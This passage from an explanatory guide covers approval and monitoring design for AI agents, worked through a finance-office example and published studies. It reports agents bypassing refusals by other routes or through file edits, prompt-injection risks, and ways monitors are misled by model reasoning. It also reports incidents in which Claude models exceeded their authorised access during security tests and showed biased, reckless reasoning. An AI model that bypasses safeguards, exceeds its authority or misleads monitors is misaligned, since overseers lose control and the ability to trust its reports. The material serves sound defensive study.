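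3. For each remaining outcome, find the smallest group that can bring it about. Include sub-agents and emergency accounts. Two agents should count as one if they use the same login or if one can instruct the other, and also if both run on the same model and read the same untrusted document.

4. Choose a second participant who can catch the likely error. A program is best for anything that a fixed rule can settle, such as whether an invoice matches an order. A different model with different information can look for oddities in work that the company can still correct. A person should decide when the action is hard to undo and no rule settles it, and it should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

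5. Look for a safer way to do the same job before asking that person. In L3M, the agent and its reviewer first try to find a version of the action that the system can undo or that stays within limits set in advance. They consult a person only if they don't find one, and the person then sees the effect of the action instead of a line of code.

6. Tie each approval to the exact action and let it work once.

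7. Try to complete the task with each participant missing, using decoy files or a test account. Jing found four defects in the system this way and none by reviewing its design. One defect made the system look stricter than it was, because a broken part refused everything. The test should be repeated whenever someone changes a model, a tool or a permission.

For the finance office, the result might look like this:

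| Step | Who prepares it | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice | Ines's agent | A program that compares it with the order and the delivery record |
| Create a supplier | Piotr or his agent | Ines, who checks that the company exists |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Piotr or his agent | Ines, who phones the supplier on a number already on file |
| Approve a payment | Ines's agent, which can only submit the request | Ruth |
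| Release a payment | A program that pays only what Ruth approved | Nobody, because Ruth's approval already covers the exact payment |

Ines and Ruth need to confirm these steps with something their agents can't operate, such as a security key that requires a button press for each approval. If Ines's agent can click "confirmed" in her browser, it can take her place as the second participant. When Piotr is on leave and Ines covers for him, Ruth has to make the phone call, because otherwise Ines could propose a new account number and confirm it herself.

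## Designing approvals that catch dangerous actions

A security key can show that Ruth pressed a button to approve a payment, but not that she checked the payment first. If she approves whatever arrives, the company still has only one check, even though the log contains two names.

A reviewer provides a second check only if they have enough time, the right information, the skill to use it and the freedom to refuse. Suppose the finance office grows and its agents submit 200 payments a day. At two minutes each, Ruth would need 6 hours and 40 minutes to review them, so she would probably stop reading. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who work with coding agents and surveyed 115. One interviewee described reading nothing when they had three hours to deliver some work. A third of those who answered the survey's permission questions said they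 had become less careful over time. This loss of attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue.

Ruth also needs to know which account will receive the money and where the number came from. A request to run `pay_batch.py` tells her neither. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

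Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Approving without close review was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, but the second gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents.

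Ruth's freedom to refuse depends partly on her employer. If her manager blames her for every late payment, she has a reason to approve doubtful ones. Her refusal also has to take effect. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route avoided what they had refused.

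### A test with 1,053 people

In auto mode, Claude Code sends risky actions to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

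The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

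| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both approved it, the two together would have stopped

137 + 800 + 6 = 943 commands, or 943 / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so asking a person about every action would have added about half a percentage point.

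The testers' mistakes overlapped a little with the classifier's. If the two had been independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16, which would have raised the total caught to only 90.5%. Stacking added so little mainly because the testers caught so few commands overall. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the total to 995 commands, or 94.5%.

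The experiment can't show whether a careful expert would do that. The testers had no code of their own at stake and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Ruth, by contrast, knows her suppliers, is responsible for the money and can phone Tarn Packaging. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way alongside a classifier. They might relax because the classifier was also checking, or pay more attention because it had removed the routine requests.

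The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier that judges their text. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells Claude Code.

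People did much better in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

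That figure isn't directly comparable with 13.6%. Yan described each action in ordinary language, the session was short, and more than a third of the requests were out of bounds. Some of these were mild enough that participants may have welcomed them, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. Still, the result suggests that the low rate in Anthropic's study reflects the study's conditions as well as the limits of human attention.

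### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users evidently do object to some kinds of request, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But they may reject a plan because it is clumsy, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions.

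Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some may therefore be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of approving its actions in advance, although an interruption can come too late to stop a payment.

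Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because the sessions came only from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data, and people in auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

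### Which actions need a person

Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without review, since users can inspect and reverse the edits with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Sorting requests by tool can let some actions skip review. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits that bypassed the classifier. When the expected command was missing, agents often edited files to get the same effect. Sorting requests by outcome, as in the earlier procedure for dividing a task, avoids this problem.

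With 200 payments a day, the finance office might sort its requests like this:

| Request | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice that matches the order and delivery record | A program | Staff can correct the entry |
| Pay a small, matching invoice to an account on file | A program, with a monthly limit for each supplier | Fixed rules can check it and cap the loss |
| Reply to a supplier's question by email | A model that reviews the reply | No fixed rule can judge the wording, and there are too many replies for Ruth |
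| Pay a large or unusual invoice | Ruth | The payment is hard to undo and needs judgement |
| Pay an account number that the agent found in an email or PDF | Nobody, because the system refuses | Staff must verify the account first |

Ruth no longer approves every payment, as she did in the smaller office. Instead, she sets the limits, which neither Ines nor the agent can change. If the program clears 180 of the day's payments, Ruth can spend ten minutes on each of the other 20 and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

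For actions the office can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. That might suit an invoice entry, but not a payment.

### Plans, steps and batches

Reviewing a plan lets Ruth object to the goal before the agent has done much work. She might approve a plan to pay this week's packaging invoices to the accounts on file, up to €60,000 in total. South describes a similar approach, in which a user approves an intention and software translates it into specific permissions. The translation can be wrong, so Ruth should see the resulting permissions as well as the sentence she approved.

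A plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, such as a new account number, so the agent should return for approval whenever it needs to depart from the plan. Each large payment still needs an approval tied to its exact content. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous.

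Checking an agent's work only at the end takes less effort, but an early mistake can make every later step wrong. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred intermediate checks to a single check at the end.

Batching lets a reviewer check the agent's proposed payments at a fixed time instead of being interrupted all day. But it also makes it easy to approve forty payments with one click and miss the bad one. The software should therefore list exceptions first, such as a new account number or an amount far above the supplier's usual bill, and require a separate decision on each. The reviewer can then approve the rest together, up to a limit on their total value.

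Fewer requests may not make people more careful. In another group in Yan's study, a model allowed eight harmless actions automatically and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than participants who reviewed all 18 did. The session was too short to show much about fatigue over a working day, but Ruth's requests need to become clearer as well as less frequent.

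The office can measure the approver's attention as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a false payment that the system will never send. It should tell her about these tests. If she misses one, it should redesign the approval request before blaming her.

### Describing the consequence

A reviewer who sees only a command may not be able to tell whether it is destructive, because its effect can depend on where it runs. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but the project's own settings determine what it deletes, and in one project that might include the source code.

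*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs a command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempts to use the network. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

One approval method gives a reviewing model a report of a command's observed effects. It was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool hid harmful behaviour, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. Without the report, the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Using a model to predict the effects instead of observing them also reduced harm, but 61.8% of the harmless versions were still blocked.

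Caper's reviewer was a model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would improve as much. But Ruth has the same problem when a request leaves out what the payment will do. A better request might read:

> Pay Tarn Packaging €18,400. The account number changed yesterday, and all earlier payments went to a different account. Nobody has confirmed the change by phone. The company may be unable to recover the money.

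The finance system should supply these facts. If the agent writes the explanation, an instruction hidden in an invoice could make it write a reassuring one. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that a request state whether the user can undo the action and how.

Caper's method works only while the effects stay inside the isolated copy, so it can't test a payment at the real bank. The office could test the payment on a copy of its ledger. That would reveal a duplicate payment or a changed account, but not whether Tarn owns the account.

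### When to refuse outright

Some requests shouldn't reach Ruth. If no normal task requires an action and a mistake would be hard to undo, asking her only creates a chance that she'll approve it by accident. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve a category of actions called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

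People are reluctant to set such limits in advance. Yan let one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask", which only postpones the decision, for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules later triggered requests that went beyond the task, the group approved 133 of 199. They blocked less than the people who had set no rules, yet felt just as much in control.

Their choice was still understandable, because they didn't know which actions were coming. "Never" can also block useful work, so the finance office should keep its list short and give people a slower route for real exceptions. For example, Ruth could make an urgent payment herself in the bank's system and have a second manager confirm it.

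A refusal should also cover the outcome, not just one way of reaching it. If the system stops the agent from changing Tarn's bank details, the agent might instead create a new supplier with the same account number. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a tired user may have given them.

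### A second model or a sandbox

In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects to relying on a model for this kind of protection because it is "non-deterministic by nature" and can't guarantee the same answer each time. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

After Anthropic published its study, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted it could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the package's tests. The command looks routine, but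 the tool steals all the data it can reach.

Caper's tests support his concern. In the tasks with a harmful tool, harm occurred in 71.6% of runs without approval and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode. The rate fell to 6.9% when Caper replaced the classifier. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier. Anthropic's own model might have done better, but no classifier can judge code it isn't given.

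Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they take a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the models provided most of the protection. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tuned them against auto mode might do better.

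The maintenance argument is stronger for a coding agent, which may need new tools every day, than for an invoice agent, which needs the same few connections every week. The finance office can maintain fixed rules that let its agent reach only the finance system and the mail server, and pay only accounts that staff have verified. Like any narrow grant, those rules would still allow some wrong actions, such as paying Tarn for boxes that never arrived. A classifier or Ruth might notice that payment, and if both missed it, the money would at least have gone to a supplier the company knows.

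## Inferring intent from behaviour

A payment to Tarn Packaging for boxes that never arrived could be fraud, a mix-up at the warehouse or an agent's error. Before responding, the company needs to know what the person or agent was trying to do, whether they had the authority to do it, and whether they deserve blame.

Whether an act was permitted doesn't always show whether the person meant well or is to blame. If Ines copies supplier records to her own laptop to finish a report at the weekend, she means well, but she has broken company policy and most people would blame her a little. If Piotr looks up a supplier's prices to sell them to a competitor, he uses a permission he has, but he is entirely to blame. A clerk who pays a convincing forged invoice may have done the job exactly as instructed. In their collection of insider cases, Gardner and colleagues look for wrongful acts, proper acts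 done badly and failures to act, and classify each as malicious or unintentional.

A control that allows or blocks a payment mainly has to check whether somebody authorised the payment. Purpose matters more to an investigator worried about what will happen next. The company considers blame last, when it decides whether to retrain someone, dismiss them or call the police.

### The critical-path model

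The critical-path model is a well-known account of how employees turn into insiders. It draws on cases of spying, sabotage and workplace violence. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes four factors that build up over time, in roughly this order:

- personal predispositions, such as alcoholism, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with criminals or a rival organisation
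- stressors, such as debt, a death in the family or a bad performance review
- concerning behaviour at work, such as arguments, absences or security violations
- a poor response from the employer, which may ignore the signs or make things worse

In one case, a company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company and, after he was caught, said he did it because security staff had humiliated him.

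Many offenders showed signs beforehand. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% had already come to their employer's attention through behaviour such as lateness, arguments or security violations. Another found that 20 of 24 convicted American spies had problems with alcohol. In a study of attacks on financial companies' systems, the insider's planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% someone else, usually a colleague, knew something specific about the plan.

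Even so, insiders are so rare that these signs are weak evidence. In the earlier company with 5 malicious employees among 4,000, suppose that 20% of the honest ones are also sometimes late or argumentative. Then 4 insiders and 799 honest employees show the sign, so only about one in 200 people who show it is an insider. The alcohol figure also means little without a matching figure for colleagues who never spied. And the cases include only people who got caught, who may have been more conspicuous than those who didn't.

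Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever commit a hostile act, and that a good response from the employer can stop someone who is heading towards one. Ruohonen's *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of research on the psychology of insiders, still calls psychological perspectives "underdeveloped". The model is probably more useful as a list of things to ask about than as a score. If Piotr is in debt and quarrelling with colleagues, his manager can ask how he is and offer help. Treating him as a suspect could give him a grievance, which is one of the risks in the model.

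### From actions to a plan

A 2024 article by Shaw for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, also includes crime scripts, the steps by which people carry out such acts. Plan recognition uses steps like these to infer a goal from someone's actions. In its simplest form, somebody writes down each relevant plan as a sequence of steps, and software looks for the plans that would explain the observed actions. More flexible versions assume that people pursue their goals fairly directly, so an action is evidence for a goal if it helps to reach that goal and would be a detour on the way to any other.

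Suppose Ines exports some supplier records, compresses them, renames the file `holiday_photos` and uploads it to a personal account. The export and compression are as consistent with an audit as with theft. The new name suggests theft, because it would make the file harder for an auditor to find. But Ines renames the file only seconds before uploading it, which leaves little time to intervene. Her intent is hard to infer sooner because the early steps of many plans look alike. Plan recognition also copes badly with mistakes, because someone who is confused doesn't take a direct route to any goal.

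Guesses about goals can also add false alarms. In Kausar and colleagues' simulated company, adding signals about intent to the basic rules raised the F1 score for identifying insiders from 0.567 to 0.774. This score combines the share of insiders caught with the share of alerts that are right. But false confirmed alerts also rose, from 33.7 to 49.3 per run, before the evidence gate removed nearly all of them. The software could also draw on explicit goals and plans assigned to the simulated staff, which is information no real employer has.

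### Five hundred supplier records

Bayes' theorem, which earlier gave the share of alerts that are right, can also compare several explanations for one event. For an explanation H and some evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is how likely the explanation was beforehand, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations.

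One evening, Ines downloads 500 supplier records. She may be preparing for an audit, she may have set the wrong filter on an export, or she may be stealing the list. This example assumes there are no other possible explanations. The figures below are invented and start from 10,000 days of clerks' work.

| Explanation | Days in 10,000 | Chance of such a download on that day | Expected downloads | Probability |
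|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 100 | 30% | 30 | 84.3% |
| Mistake | 50 | 10% | 5 | 14.0% |
| Theft | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 1.7% |

A thief is twice as likely as a clerk with an audit to download this many records, but audits are a hundred times as common as thefts, so the download is still fifty times as likely to be for an audit. It justifies little more than asking Ines about it.

Ruth phones the auditors and learns that there is no audit. Removing the audit's 30 leaves 5 for a mistake and 0.6 for theft, so the probability of a mistake rises to 89.3% and the probability of theft to 10.7%. Leaving out an innocent explanation can do more damage than getting its probability slightly wrong. If Ruth had considered only an audit and a theft, she would have concluded that Ines was certainly a thief.

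The result also depends on the starting figures, which a company seldom knows. If clerks tried to steal data on ten days in 10,000 instead of one, the probability that the original download was theft would be 14.6%.

### Decoy files

A decoy is a file, account or password that looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so there is reason to question anyone who opens or uses it. The finance office could put a spreadsheet called `supplier_bank_logins` in a shared folder and record who opens it.

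Suppose that a clerk preparing for an audit would open it 1% of the time, a clerk struggling with an export 2% and a thief 40%. If Ines opens it after her download, and Ruth hasn't yet phoned the auditors, each figure from the first table shrinks by a different amount:

| Explanation | Expected downloads | Chance of opening the decoy | Both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 46.9% |
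| Mistake | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 15.6% |
| Theft | 0.6 | 40% | 0.24 | 37.5% |

The odds of theft were 0.6 to 35, or about 1 to 58. Opening the decoy multiplied them by 35, and they are now 0.24 to 0.40, or 3 to 5. That is strong evidence, but Ines is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. If Ruth also rules out an audit, the probability of theft reaches 71%.

If Ines leaves the decoy alone, the probability of theft falls only from 1.7% to 1.0%, since most thieves wouldn't have opened it either.

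The calculation works only if opening the decoy takes a separate decision. If the decoy were one of the 500 records, the download would have included it whatever Ines intended, and Ruth would learn nothing new from it. Backup programs and virus scanners also open files, so the office has to exclude their activity from the count.

#### When an agent opens everything

Opening a decoy is weaker evidence when an agent does it, because agents search widely. If Ines asks her agent to find Tarn Packaging's account number, it may open every spreadsheet in the folder within a few seconds, including the decoy. Suppose an agent would open the decoy in 30% of such tasks when working normally and in 60% when hijacked. Opening it then only doubles the odds that someone has hijacked the agent. If those odds were 1 to 58 beforehand, the probability of a hijacking is still only about 3%.

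A decoy password gives better evidence if the alarm goes off when somebody tries to log in with it. An agent can read a password just by opening a file, but the task shouldn't require using it. Even so, the alarm wouldn't show that the agent was hostile. The agent in Anthropic's log that hit a login error and looked for other credentials was trying to finish its job, and it might well have tried a planted one. The alarm would have correctly shown that the agent had exceeded its authority, but not why.

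An agent may also work out that a file is a decoy. In one set of simulated security exercises, Anthropic found that its models took severely harmful actions only when they thought something about the situation was fake. An agent that notices a clumsy decoy might therefore conclude that it is in a test and that its actions don't matter. This is speculation, because the exercises didn't involve decoys. A company could try its decoys on a copy of its system before relying on them.

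### Asking what the request covers

A company usually has a written record of what the user asked an agent to do, so it can compare the agent's actions with that request instead of guessing at a motive from 500 downloaded records. If Ines asked only for Tarn's account number, her request doesn't cover exporting every supplier's record, whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked or pursuing a goal of its own. Software can check whether the request covers an action before the action happens.

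#### How Claude Code's classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode asks a model this question about each risky action. Anthropic's account of the original version, whose classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the process in detail:

1. Fixed rules let some actions through, such as reading files. Users can add rules of their own, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
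2. Whenever a tool returns a file or web page, a separate probe looks for hidden instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that tells the agent to concentrate on what the user asked for.
3. When the agent proposes an action that the rules don't settle, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or anything that the tools returned.
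4. The classifier works out what the action would really do. If the agent has written a script and now wants to run it, the classifier judges the contents of the script.
5. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or sending data to a service the user never mentioned. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and finally what the user asked for.
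6. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again in a second stage and reasons about it before deciding.
7. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also leaves out tool results because they can carry hidden instructions, so a line in Tarn's PDF can't reach the classifier directly. In tests of other combinations, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the explanations and tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous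 actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier can't tell where a detail in a tool call came from, because the call looks the same whatever the source. If the agent proposes a payment to a certain account, the account number could come from the supplier record or the PDF, or the agent could have made it up.

#### Results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained real, ordinary tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second contained real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third contained artificial attempts to send confidential data out of the company.

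| | Blocked, of 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed, of 52 overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through about five more overeager actions and 39 more leaks. With only 52 overeager cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

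As with insiders, most alarms will be false if dangerous actions are rare. If 5 in every 10,000 actions are overeager, the classifier will block about 4 of the 5, along with about 40 harmless actions. But a wrongly blocked agent usually tries again another way, so the classifier can be wrong far more often than an investigator can. Few people review permission requests carefully, but Anthropic still doesn't recommend the classifier as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

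### Why the misses happen

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite work that other people have already saved. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one.

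The same thing could easily happen in the finance office. Ines might tell her agent to sort out the Tarn invoice an hour after approving a new account number for a different supplier. Her instruction and the earlier approval both look like consent, but neither covers a change to Tarn's bank details. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

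Explicit words can also strongly sway auto mode towards allowing an action. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, had an agent propose a series of actions and recorded auto mode's verdict on each. When the instruction was in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every action. This is partly by design, since a user is normally entitled to decide. But the protection then depends on who really wrote the message. If Ines pastes a supplier's email into her request, the classifier may read the supplier's words as hers.

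Sub-agents create a similar problem. The main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any task it hands over would look fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it.

#### Stating the scope

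Anthropic's own employees may write clearer requests than most people. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the user had authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measured how much a clearer request helps by having the checkers in three coding products judge the same recorded actions twice, first with the original request and then with an added statement of what that request covered.

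| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples are small, with 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 35 for Qwen Code and 84 for Codex, and the fall in Codex's wrongful blocks could be due to chance. But a stricter checker normally misses fewer out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocks more legitimate ones. Here both kinds of error fell, which suggests the checkers had lacked information about what the user wanted.

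Other information helped much less. When the checkers were also given tool results, and then current details of whatever the action would change, they still missed about 60% of out-of-scope actions, although wrongful blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no verdict. As a result, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrongful blocks in a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

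Ines could therefore improve the check on her agent by telling it to pay the invoice to the account on file and not to change any supplier record. She won't think of every limit, so the company could add the standard ones to each request automatically.

### Relevance, sources and reasoning

A defence called Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. That would stop a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, because sending the list doesn't help pay Tarn. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an action's relevance to the task doesn't give the agent authority to take it. An overeager action is relevant almost by definition. An agent that takes an account number from a two-year-old email does so to complete the payment. An attacker can also make an instruction relevant by presenting their own account as Tarn's new one.

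AttriGuard tests whether outside text caused an action by replaying the agent's step with that text's influence reduced. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the outside text probably caused it. ToolFence, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks where sensitive details came from. In the finance office, it could require every account number to come from the supplier record. Claude Code's classifier lacks the information to make this check.

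Tracing is less helpful when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. If Ines says "do what Tarn's email asks", the email is supposed to influence the agent, and the company still has to decide which of the email's requests are acceptable. Tracing also misses bad decisions that originate in the model. For example, an agent may split a payment in two to stay under an approval limit without any outside instruction.

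A monitor can also read the agent's reasoning, which may reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless. Claude Code's classifier would miss such a case because it does not receive the reasoning. However, the reasoning may leave out the real purpose or convince the monitor that nothing is wrong.

Reading an agent's reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. Anthropic saw both effects when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later ran a monitor that read this reasoning, the monitor treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% without the reasoning.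 In another incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor probably caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it had noticed.

Anthropic also found that auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the model in a third incident, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's rate may have been low because its work looked like an ordinary security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. Here too, the classifier had difficulty judging how far permission extended.

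### Telling recklessness from concealment

In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have acted as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should have avoided such a strong claim, which rested on what the models had written. A model that kept calling its surroundings simulated might have made an honest mistake, or it might have known the truth and concealed it. It might also have been reckless, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

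The investigators found no attempt to hide evidence of the model's actions in any of the four incidents, and no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task. This counts against concealment, but a model could leave its actions visible and still be misleading about its reasons.

They next tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the system was real. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

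The investigators also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when promised that the operators wouldn't read the answer. The increase hints that the model was holding something back, but its answers also changed with the wording of the questions, so they are poor evidence of what it believed.

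In the most useful test, which no employer could run on a human clerk, the investigators went back to a point before a harmful action, changed the evidence and let the model continue. At one such point, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about 45% of the time either way. This is close to what criminal law often treats as recklessness, which is knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

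Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed that it was allowed to act against its target. It already thought the target was a real company, so further proof of this barely changed its behaviour, and it acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. When the investigators added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of those runs involved only reading. A direct note from the operator brought the rate to zero. The two models had behaved in similar ways, but a clear statement about authority would have been enough to stop only Opus 4.7.

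The timing of a reminder also matters. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a message restating the task's limits came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. The finance office should therefore repeat the important limits when the agent is about to pay, as well as in the morning's instructions.

Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these the tools found a sign that it also represented the surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. Overall, it found that the models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way, but did not try to evade oversight. It is still uncertain whether Mythos 5 believed what it said about its surroundings. Anthropic was judging its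 own products, and it has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate the same incidents.

Another rerun suggests a remedy. The research model had started to go wrong after its assigned target shut down, which made its task impossible. When the investigators gave it a way to end the task without penalty, it ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering the problem.

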